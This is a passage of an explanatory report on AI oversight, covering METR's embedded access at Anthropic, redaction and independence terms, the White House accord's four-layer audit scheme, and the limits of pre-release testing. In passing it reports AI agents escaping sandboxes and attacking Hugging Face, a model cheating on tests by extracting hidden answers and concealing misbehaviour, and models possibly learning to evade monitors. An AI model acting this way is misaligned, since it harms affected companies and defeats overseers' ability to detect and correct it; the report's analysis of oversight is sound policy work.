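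The number of evaluators at work can be smaller than the number with laptops. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's November assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. That is a respectable amount of work on one question, but it would not be enough to watch a whole company, so METR will have to choose what to look at.

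The largest improvement on METR's earlier terms is that Anthropic loses its veto over publication. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the August Risk Report, Anthropic had the right to stop publication and to redact any of the text. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. Even an unused veto can affect a report, because an author who knows about it may soften a sentence in advance. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they expected different terms for future work.

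Under the October terms, Anthropic can require redactions only in categories it set beforehand. The examples given are customer data, legally privileged communications, and information about model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

The weakness in these terms is that Anthropic decides whether a piece of information falls within one of the categories, according to EconoTimes. Suppose METR found that a new model design made the chain of thought useless for monitoring. The public would have good reason to know, but the finding would also be information about the model's architecture, so Anthropic could demand its removal. METR could then tell readers that Anthropic had removed something important and that METR disagreed with the removal, but it could not tell them what the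 finding was.

Legal privilege could cause a similar difficulty after an incident, because companies often ask lawyers to lead internal investigations, which can make the resulting documents confidential. There is no sign that Anthropic has used lawyers to keep safety findings from the public. Still, the parties would be prudent to settle how privilege applies before a serious incident.

METR's right to object publicly offers some protection, since an expert organisation will say so if a company redacts carelessly. It protects better against a single unjustified redaction than against repeated ones, because journalists will report the first complaint but may well ignore later ones.

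The narrow categories also did not apply to METR's first large publication after the announcement. For its November assessment of AI-driven research, METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything METR saw. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR began the work two months before the October announcement, which may explain the older, broader terms. It will not be clear how narrow the new categories are until METR publishes something important under them.

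Neither Сизов nor EconoTimes mentions a power for METR to delay or stop the release of a model, or a duty on Anthropic to respond to METR's findings or correct the faults it identifies. METR could conclude that a safeguard was inadequate and publish that conclusion without obstruction, and Anthropic could still carry on as before. Anthropic's reputation would suffer somewhat, but the company would decide for itself whether to accept that.

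It is just as uncertain how long METR may stay. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) calls the access "permanent", a stronger word than Amodei's "ongoing". Ongoing access has no planned end, but one party could still end it. The two accounts of the October terms give no minimum period or notice period, and no rule about what METR may publish if Anthropic asks it to leave. The separate agreement on the four incidents did have an initial term of eight weeks.

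It would be more useful to guarantee METR the right to publish its findings and the circumstances of its departure after it leaves than to give it a long fixed term. The team is most likely to lose its access after finding something embarrassing, which is when the public would most need to hear from it. If METR could publish anyway, Anthropic would have much less to gain by ending the arrangement.

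### METR's conditions and the missing standard

METR published its own statement on how it approaches work with AI companies on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. As one condition, METR wants to be able to disclose whether a company has used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing information. It applied this condition in the November assessment. METR also says it will reduce its conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in each assessment.

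These conditions help a reader judge a report, but they don't make it an assurance that the company is safe. METR has tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees all the leading laboratories and would tell the public if anything really concerning were happening. A company with METR's staff in its offices stands to benefit from that misunderstanding, even without encouraging it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, explained a deeper reason for modesty in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game them. Their safety claims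 are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

An auditor in that position has no firm standard to audit against. Cotra concludes that outside investigators should mainly produce evidence, by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Readers would still have to trust METR not to lie about what it saw, but they could use the evidence to form their own judgments on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on METR's.

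Cotra expects three benefits from publishing:

- AI companies would learn what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves. Private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward, so researchers rely on one another's public papers, which seldom go into enough detail.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less than the companies' employees do from moving fast, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
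- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a careless or overly friendly investigation looks much the same as a good one.

This argument partly conflicts with Amodei's plan. He calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, but Cotra doubts that there is yet much to verify. Even without a mature science of alignment, an evaluator can check some factual matters, such as whether Anthropic ran a test it said it would run or told the public about every serious incident. But the evaluator cannot certify that a finished safety case is good enough. Amodei's checkpoints would need that judgment, because a company would have to show matching evidence of safety before going further.

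The more serious objection to Cotra is that publishing evidence can be dangerous. Details of how a company trains its models could help competitors build more capable ones, so someone who wants AI to develop more slowly has a principled reason to keep those details secret. Anthropic also has a commercial reason. An outsider cannot tell whether a given redaction was made for one of these reasons or both.

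Anthropic has conceded part of Cotra's point. Liam Byrne, who chairs a British House of Commons committee, asked about the redactions in METR's November report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, declining to supply the missing information but accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White called this a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing.

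The trade-off is probably easier for some subjects than for others. A description of how a company monitors its agents, or why the monitoring missed something, could help an attacker but does little to help competitors build a more capable model. An account of why the company's research has become faster comes much closer to telling competitors how to speed up their own. Cotra's case for openness is therefore stronger for safety practices than for the speed of research, the subject METR took up in November.

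Cotra admits that METR falls short of the ideal even without a company's interference. Its report on the Hugging Face attack has an appendix on methods, but METR did not publish its code or the instructions it gave the AI agents that helped read the transcripts. She thinks a careful reader of the report is in about as good a position to interpret the events as she is. She may be overestimating the reader's position, because METR relied heavily on agents whose instructions the reader cannot see.

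Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, raised a related difficulty on the day Anthropic announced its terms. EconoTimes reports her view that access alone does not make an evaluation credible. Evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are testing, and if they use inconsistent methods, nobody can compare their results. Repeating a test may also require the model's weights, which Anthropic does not release. In that case, a university laboratory could not repeat METR's test on the same model, even if METR published every step.

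Solaiman also warned about testing a model without the software around it. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model tools and information and carries out its commands. A weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may misjudge what the agent can do. Testing whole agents is still expensive. The harness's effect on performance is a good argument for embedding evaluators in the company, because with access to internal tools they can examine agents as employees use them. A test result can also go out of date when the company improves the harness, even if the model stays the same.

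### Who pays the evaluators, and whom they know

Anthropic's standard is that an evaluator should have no equity in the company it assesses and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the simplest condition, financial independence, because it runs on donations and takes no payment from frontier companies for its assessments.

METR does accept tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data for the November assessment. Gyges objects that tokens are worth money and are the main product the companies sell, so someone who accepts millions of dollars' worth of them is not independent. METR says it also uses companies' tokens for research and engineering, so a company that withdrew them could make METR's other work slower or more expensive. A foundation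 or a government could remove this problem by paying for the tokens.

Gyges traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR later separated. Gyges concedes that METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits to having no proof.

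Some of the people who pay for scrutiny of Anthropic may grow richer when Anthropic does, though none of this shows that a donor changed a finding. Financial auditors also have a conflict of interest, since their clients pay them, and the law imposes rules on disclosure and disqualification to address it. METR has its own conflict-of-interest policy, but no outside authority enforces it.

Curi reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also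 hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have built frontier models are well placed to evaluate them. They have a point, because few people know how a frontier model is made without having worked at a company that makes one. This makes Solaiman's demand for expertise and Gyges's demand for distance hard to satisfy together. A former Anthropic employee may know which records to ask for, but may also be slow to think badly of old colleagues, or own shares that would breach Anthropic's rule on equity.

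Waiting periods and recusal would help with the clearest cases. For example, someone who joined METR from Anthropic could spend a year or two assessing other companies, and sell any Anthropic shares, before working on Anthropic. But METR has only about 35 employees, so each recusal would noticeably reduce the staff available to assess a company.

The need for access may influence METR's judgment more than money or friendship does. After its investigation at OpenAI, METR admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgment calls. An embedded team has more to lose because it will want to return to the same company. A legal right of entry would solve this problem, because METR could then offend Anthropic without risking its access. More donations would not solve it, nor would replacing all of METR's staff with people who have no ties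 to Anthropic.

Accenture, a consulting firm, presents a different conflict of interest. Anthropic named it as an evaluator alongside SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Accenture has far more people than METR and long experience of working inside other companies. It also earns money by helping businesses adopt new technology, so it may have a commercial interest in good relations with a leading AI developer. A firm of its size is unlikely to depend on Anthropic financially, so it could meet Anthropic's standard and still have a reason to avoid a quarrel. Accenture could remedy this by publishing what business it does with Anthropic and keeping the people who do that work apart from the evaluators.

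Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face and several other organisations. Hugging Face has been attacked by misbehaving agents, so it has good reason to take them seriously. Several evaluators with different loyalties would be less likely to all miss the same fault, provided that they examine the same things. If SecureBio examines only biological risks and METR only loss of control, each risk still has only one evaluator.

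Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese laboratories could review one another's models. Competitors would have the expertise and no incentive to be lenient, but they would have an incentive to exaggerate one another's faults and learn one another's secrets. Curi reports that some people think the idea is unlikely to get far.

Anthropic has acknowledged that the arrangement needs outside support. It set 15 December as its target for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. Those are the right subjects, but it is a little odd for the company under evaluation to draft the proposal, and legislators would do well to ask METR and its critics for proposals too.

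### OpenAI's matching promise

In the week after Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic, OpenAI's most concrete step was a narrower one, a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour to the public, which it published after identifying six new incidents. Under the framework, which Curi reports is voluntary, outside auditors would help with the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, director of the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed what the companies were doing but said relying on their goodwill was not enough.

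An auditor who arrives after an incident does a different job from an evaluator who is already inside the company. OpenAI tried the first arrangement in August, when it invited METR's investigators in and chose the dates they would examine. Under that arrangement, outsiders start looking only after the company notices a problem or admits to one, and OpenAI was slow to notice in July.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has since given any outside team the continuous access that Altman promised. He pledged to match Anthropic's terms a month before Anthropic published them, so OpenAI could not yet have known what it was agreeing to on redaction or publication. To keep the promise as Altman made it, OpenAI would have to give up any veto over its evaluators' reports and let the evaluators comment publicly on what it removes.

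## What the White House accord commits companies to

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to supervise their own models more closely and to let outsiders check that supervision. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord does not limit how fast AI may improve, although Amodei had asked for such limits seventeen days before he signed it.

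### The signatories and the name

The Accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump and one executive from each company signed it, and Trump published both pages on Truth Social, his social network.

| Company | Signatory | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Chief executive |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive |
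| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Chief executive |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | President |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Founder |

Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. In December, the White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop large models. Nvidia probably has the least to supervise because it earns most of its money from chips.

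The Accord's name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. In most writing about AI, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, and the Sanders and Casar bill would ban it in roughly that sense. On the day of the signing, Trump issued an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order applies to federal agencies, and Basu reports that Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law.

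The signatories therefore made promises about the frontier models they train and sell now, not about future superintelligent systems. The document's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes it better.

### The four layers

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, goes through the document almost clause by clause. The signatories begin by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have ways of resolving problems promptly, and four layers of controls and audits:

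1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
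3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators. It ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

Large companies supervise their accounts in much the same way. Bookkeepers record transactions, internal auditors check the bookkeepers, an outside firm checks the accounts, and the board's audit committee hears from all of them. A mistake has to get past several groups, some of which have no reason to hide it.

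This only works if the groups don't all depend on the same information. An outside auditor who had relied on Anthropic's first search of its test runs in July would have missed the fourth break-in, and so would a board committee that relied on the auditor. An auditor therefore needs access to the raw records as well as the company's summary.

The best feature of the first layer is that it covers training. A promise limited to products would not have covered the research model behind most of the trouble at Hugging Face. However, monitoring a model in training is not the same as testing it before release, and none of the four layers makes a model's release depend on any result.

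### A break-in during training

Suppose a model in training is working on a programming exercise when it finds a route to the internet that its developers overlooked and enters a server owned by a company unrelated to the exercise.

In the first layer, software that monitors network traffic or the model's chain of thought should detect this and alert the staff running the training. They stop the run, cut the connection and save the records. Engineers then close the route the model used and look for anything in the training that rewarded it for breaking out.

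The internal team checks the fix. It could rerun the exercise to see whether the model escapes by another route, and find out how long the alert took to arrive and whether anyone ignored an earlier one. If the team is not satisfied, it needs authority to keep the run stopped. Companies are supposed to "empower" the team, but the Accord does not list its powers.

Those powers matter a good deal. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, recounts a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. No one at OpenAI had the power to overrule executives who were in a hurry, even though staff had seen the danger.

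The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls and detection work in general, not just whether the fix worked. It might therefore not hear of the break-in until its next assessment, and the Accord sets no interval between assessments. A thorough auditor would also stage a harmless break-in to see whether anyone noticed.

All the reports go to the board committee. The staff who run the controls report what happened, the internal team reports whether the fix works, and the auditor reports whether the company would catch another case. If the reports differ, the committee can ask why. It must then make sure the company fixes any remaining problems.

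The four layers don't require anyone in this chain to tell the server's owner, the government or the public about the break-in. Other laws might require disclosure, for example if the model had taken personal data. The organisations that Anthropic reached after its own incidents had noticed nothing until it told them.

The second layer would probably have helped OpenAI most in July, because an internal team responsible for following up odd behaviour might have connected the signs from May with the outage early that month. The fourth layer would have added less, because OpenAI's board had already set up a safety committee with independent oversight in 2024, and such a committee can do little about problems that nobody reports to it.

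### How far the wording binds

According to Mascellino, the Accord says that companies "should" establish the four layers. ANI's report uses "must" and "mandates" instead, which makes the document sound like a regulation. "Should" alone would only describe good practice, which a company could agree with and never follow. But the closing lines can fairly be called a promise, because the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it.

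However, the promise had no deadline, so a company could have said in good faith for a year or more that it was still building its layers.

The phrase "as intended" is a less obvious weakness. The company decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor assesses whether they do it. Financial auditors in the United States distinguish between a control's design and its operation, because a badly designed control can still work as designed. For example, a company might intend to review a random 1% of its test transcripts. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, and such a review would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. An auditor who checked only whether the company had reviewed its 1% would have found nothing wrong. The Accord does not stop a better auditor from saying that 1% is far too little, but the company would still have kept its promise.

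The phrase "unintended ways" has a similar problem. It covers the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI intended its agents to stay in their sandboxes, but not a company deliberately letting a model hack something it shouldn't.

#### Independence

The third and fourth layers depend on the word "independent", which the Accord leaves companies to interpret. Each company chooses its own auditor and would normally pay for the audit. ANI's account includes no rule on whether the auditor may own shares in the company or sell it other services, or on how long the auditor may stay. Anthropic's own standard for evaluators is stricter.

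Companies may also choose between an auditor and an evaluator. An accountancy firm that checks whether staff followed a procedure would qualify, and so would METR, which tests models and reads transcripts. The two would find different things, so a company worried about what an outsider might discover would prefer the auditor, and it could satisfy the Accord without giving an expert on misalignment any access.

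Even a willing company may struggle to find a good auditor. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

The independence of the board committee depends on who controls the board. American stock exchanges generally count a listed company's directors as independent if they have no material relationship with the company, but a controlling shareholder can still influence them. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace a director who opposes him, including one on the safety committee. The committee still has some value, because a director who resigned in protest would attract attention, but it is weaker than it would be at a company where no one person chooses the board.

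#### Publication

None of the four layers includes a duty to publish. The board committee receives the auditor's findings, and the public has to rely on the company's account of them. The signatories nevertheless wrote that the layers would give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" that the technology works as intended. Zuckerberg also stressed public confidence at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

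California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) goes further than the Accord by legally requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain critical incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the law's implementation. METR's terms with Anthropic also go beyond the Accord. METR may publish its assessments without the company's approval, whereas the Accord would allow a signatory to forbid its auditor to publish anything.

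#### Moral obligation

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that breaks it faces no fine, and no official has the job of deciding whether a company has broken it.

A public promise can still affect what people do. An engineer who objects to skipping a safety check can now point to a document the chief executive signed. Journalists and customers can ask whether the company has appointed its auditor. But moral pressure works only if people know about a breach, and without publication, outsiders would mostly learn of one from a leak or an accident.

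Existing law may make the promise a little easier to enforce. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has pursued companies that broke their published privacy promises. Publicly traded companies must not mislead investors, so a false claim that an auditor had approved the controls could lead to a court case. But these laws punish deception, and a company that openly abandoned the Accord would not be deceiving anyone. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with the misuse of AI.

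The administration also has informal power. It took Anthropic's best models off the market in June without an accord to rely on, and it could presumably do something similar to a company that ignored its promise. But it could also do so to a company that had merely annoyed the president, so the threat encourages companies to stay on good terms with Trump at least as much as to carry out the four layers.

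### The dispute over self-policing

Trump compared the Accord to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He told reporters that one reason to let the companies police themselves is that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. He said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would catch anyone who used the models for harm.

Trump's two arguments work better for criminals who misuse AI than for the kind of incident that led to the Accord. Even a company's own engineers, who know its models best, can fail to understand such complex systems. Anthropic examined its own incidents in July and mostly blamed the set-up, but in September it had to admit faults in the models. At Hugging Face, the FBI would have had no obvious culprit to catch, since no person ordered that attack.

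David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, credited the president in a post on X that Basu quotes. He described the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety, which fits his earlier reply to Amodei. In his view, the people who make the technology should answer for it without a new agency telling them to. When Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits at the end of November, Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, usually at the expense of smaller competitors.

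A voluntary accord avoids that danger because it applies only to the companies that sign it. Google's promises don't oblige a start-up with ten employees to hire an auditor or set up a board committee. The Accord also doesn't restrain a reckless developer that never signed it.

Vice President J. D. Vance also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The practical argument for this is good, but it rests more on the state of Congress than on the merits of self-policing. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposed laws in an earlier report by the House AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive". The companies agreed on the Accord within weeks of the summer's disclosures. They also agreed to meet regularly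 to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They can do this much faster than Congress can amend a statute, but they can also lower the standards just as fast.

The Accord's regular meetings may matter more than they appear to, because Amodei's plan needs frontier companies to coordinate, which antitrust law makes difficult. The meetings let competitors discuss safety with the president's approval, though that approval doesn't exempt them from antitrust law. So far the companies have agreed to discuss standards, but not the speed of development.

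The Accord also won some support from people outside the government who distrust regulation. Londono (2026) wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, that the framework was "in many ways a positive step" but left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects self-policing. Duball quotes him telling NPR that the only way to reduce AI's harms is through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. He said the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

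His point about costs is hard to answer. A developer that skips a month of security work gains a month on its rivals. If its model then breaks into another company, that company has to investigate the damage, replace its passwords and perhaps explain the breach to its customers. A moral promise doesn't change these incentives, but liability does, because the developer would have to pay for the damage.

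A court in San Francisco may help decide how much liability already exists. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, under a California law against unauthorised access to computers. They argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. Anthropic sees the same risk and warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

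Liability also has limits, because lawsuits take years and begin after the damage is done, and no company could pay for the kind of catastrophe Amodei fears. Still, companies are likely to worry more about the financial risk of lawsuits than about the Accord.

The companies' earlier promises also give reason to doubt self-policing. Five of the six companies, all except xAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, including internal and external security testing. Three of the five have since disclosed that their models got out of test environments. The commitments may have prevented other incidents, but the new board committees are at best a modest reason to expect a second set of voluntary promises to work better.

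Zuckerberg and Amodei, who both signed the Accord, told reporters that it was "a start", and Amodei added that ways of dealing with AI's risks were still under discussion. The document says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Open Magazine took this to mean that the White House was weighing binding rules. That seems optimistic, since Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and Sacks treated the Accord as if it had settled the issue.

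### The December deadlines

Officials from the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies on 3 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is one of its vice chairs. Semafor reported the deadlines first, and the White House posted them that evening from one of its X accounts. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments that each company made.

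| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of the board, which will check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

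The dates fix the most obvious fault of the September text, because a company without an auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline. Requiring companies to announce their roadmaps also adds a little openness, because outsiders will be able to compare the plans and later ask whether each company followed its own.

Some of the commitments are easy to meet. Anthropic already has teams that assess the risks of its models, and it may only need to give one of them the right instructions. The commitment on the board is even weaker, because a company that aims to hold a meeting but doesn't hold one has arguably kept it.

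The standards due in January could matter more, because they would give auditors something definite to check. But they are minimum *internal* standards. If each company writes its own, the six sets may differ widely, and a company with low standards will find them easier to meet. The schedule is also a little awkward, because the companies must hire their auditors by the end of December but have until the end of January to put in place the standards for the controls those auditors will assess. If a company shares a draft, an auditor who starts early could criticise it before the standards take effect.

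Four weeks is a short time for six large companies to find auditors who understand frontier models. METR is small and does its assessments without payment, so "hire" does not describe its work well. The September text's wording, which was about partnering with an "auditor or evaluator", would fit METR better, and Anthropic could reasonably say it has had such a partner since October. Companies that don't yet have an evaluator may turn to the big accountancy and consulting firms, which have plenty of staff but much less experience detecting misaligned models.

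A company would meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan points out that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

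## Did the pledges lead to METR's access, and do they require tests before release?

Anthropic opened its announcement of 15 October by citing both Amodei's essay and the Accord, before reporting that it had "started to give employee-like access" to METR. The essay probably explains why METR got standing access on better terms. But METR had been reviewing Anthropic's work for most of a year before the essay appeared, and had already begun its largest assessment of the company. The Accord can hardly have led to the access, since Anthropic had committed itself seventeen days before signing the Accord.

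### METR's work before the essay

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. Anthropic's report was a pilot on sabotage, the danger that a model might secretly undermine the people using it. For the review, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic was therefore already giving METR this kind of access, though for one report at a time.

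METR's access was already widening at four companies months before Amodei promised anything. METR's *Updates* list its review of a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026, and the publication two weeks later of results from its three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems. For the *Frontier Risk Report* in May, METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had had before. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It also had money for more of this work, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly for risk assessments and investigations of incidents.

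In November, Business Insider reported that METR staff had spent nearly three months inside Anthropic, which would put their arrival in August. That fits METR's assessment of AI-driven research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. The assessment began a month before the essay, so the essay cannot have led to it. But the dates don't show that METR's staff had employee-like access from the first day, and Anthropic's use of the word "started" in mid-October suggests that they did not.

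The investigation of the four break-ins also came before the pledges. Anthropic had signed the agreement for it by 9 September, after its own incidents and after OpenAI had given METR's investigators access.

### What the essay changed

Without Amodei's essay, METR would probably still have reviewed the August Risk Report, investigated the break-ins and finished its assessment of AI-driven research. Each project would have had its own agreement. METR's ongoing access and its freedom to publish without an Anthropic veto seem to be new since the essay.

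The essay's influence is clearer in Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) appeared on 18 September, six days after the essay and eleven days before the Accord. It describes the partnership as an important step toward Amodei's commitment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

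Two companies are unlikely to have agreed on sums like that in six days, so they had presumably been talking before the essay appeared. This makes it hard to establish cause. Amodei runs Anthropic, so when he promises something and the company then does it, the promise may only publicly announce a decision that he and his colleagues had already made. The incidents of the summer could have led to both the promise and the company's action.

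The public promise still matters, because many people would now notice if Anthropic let its agreements with METR lapse in the autumn. It also broadened the evaluators' task. Before the essay, METR mostly examined a particular document, system or event. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans for evaluators from several organisations to verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of AI research that AI performs.

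### What the Accord added

The Accord commits signatories to less than Anthropic had already promised. A signatory can comply by using an outside auditor who visits, has no company laptop and publishes nothing. Companies also faced pressure from Congress. According to EconoTimes, the House science committee held a briefing on loss-of-control incidents on 15 September with representatives of Anthropic, METR, Hugging Face and OpenAI.

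Anthropic still had a good reason to cite the Accord, because it needed an external auditor or evaluator to meet its commitment to the White House, and METR qualified. The Accord may also make the arrangement more durable. If Anthropic ended METR's access, it would have to find another auditor or evaluator or break a commitment that its chief executive signed beside the president. The Accord could have a larger effect on the other five signatories, because only Anthropic and OpenAI among the six had promised embedded evaluators in September.

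### What a test before release can show

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model before the public or customers can use it. An outside tester usually works through an API, which lets another program send requests to the model. The tester gives the model a set of tasks over a week or two and writes a summary, which the company may publish in its system card. Testing at this point makes sense because the company can still fix a fault, add a safeguard or withhold the model before anyone outside relies on it.

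METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how little a test can settle. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different estimates depending on how it treated the cheating:

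- about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure;
- about 71 hours if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating;
- more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

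The part on alignment looks worse in hindsight. METR knew that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed. It reasoned that a company that caught these faults would probably catch more dangerous ones, and it gave OpenAI credit for its extensive monitoring of models in internal use. Twelve days after METR published this, agents at OpenAI, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, opened the message board they used in the Hugging Face attack, and the monitoring was slow to detect this.

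METR had warned that if later models showed fewer faults, they might just have learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional test before release could not rule this out, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems". This is the strongest argument for embedded evaluators.

Tests required only before release would also come too late if the danger starts earlier. METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, and such a requirement would not have applied to the internal research model behind most of the trouble in July.

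Early access also creates a security risk, because it gives thieves another way to reach an unreleased model. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

### What the pledges say about releases

Readers could easily take the Accord as a promise that outsiders will test each new version of Claude before its public release. Companies are to monitor their models "during training and deployment", according to Mascellino, and training comes before release. The Accord also provides for an external "auditor or evaluator", and evaluators often test models.

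The details don't support this reading. The company does its own monitoring during training. The outsider assesses whether the company's controls work, and could do that once a year by examining records, without testing any new model. The pledges don't require the assessment to come before a release, and neither do the deadlines set in December. A company may ask its auditor to test every model, and the minimum standards due at the end of January could include such tests, but either would go beyond what the companies signed in September.

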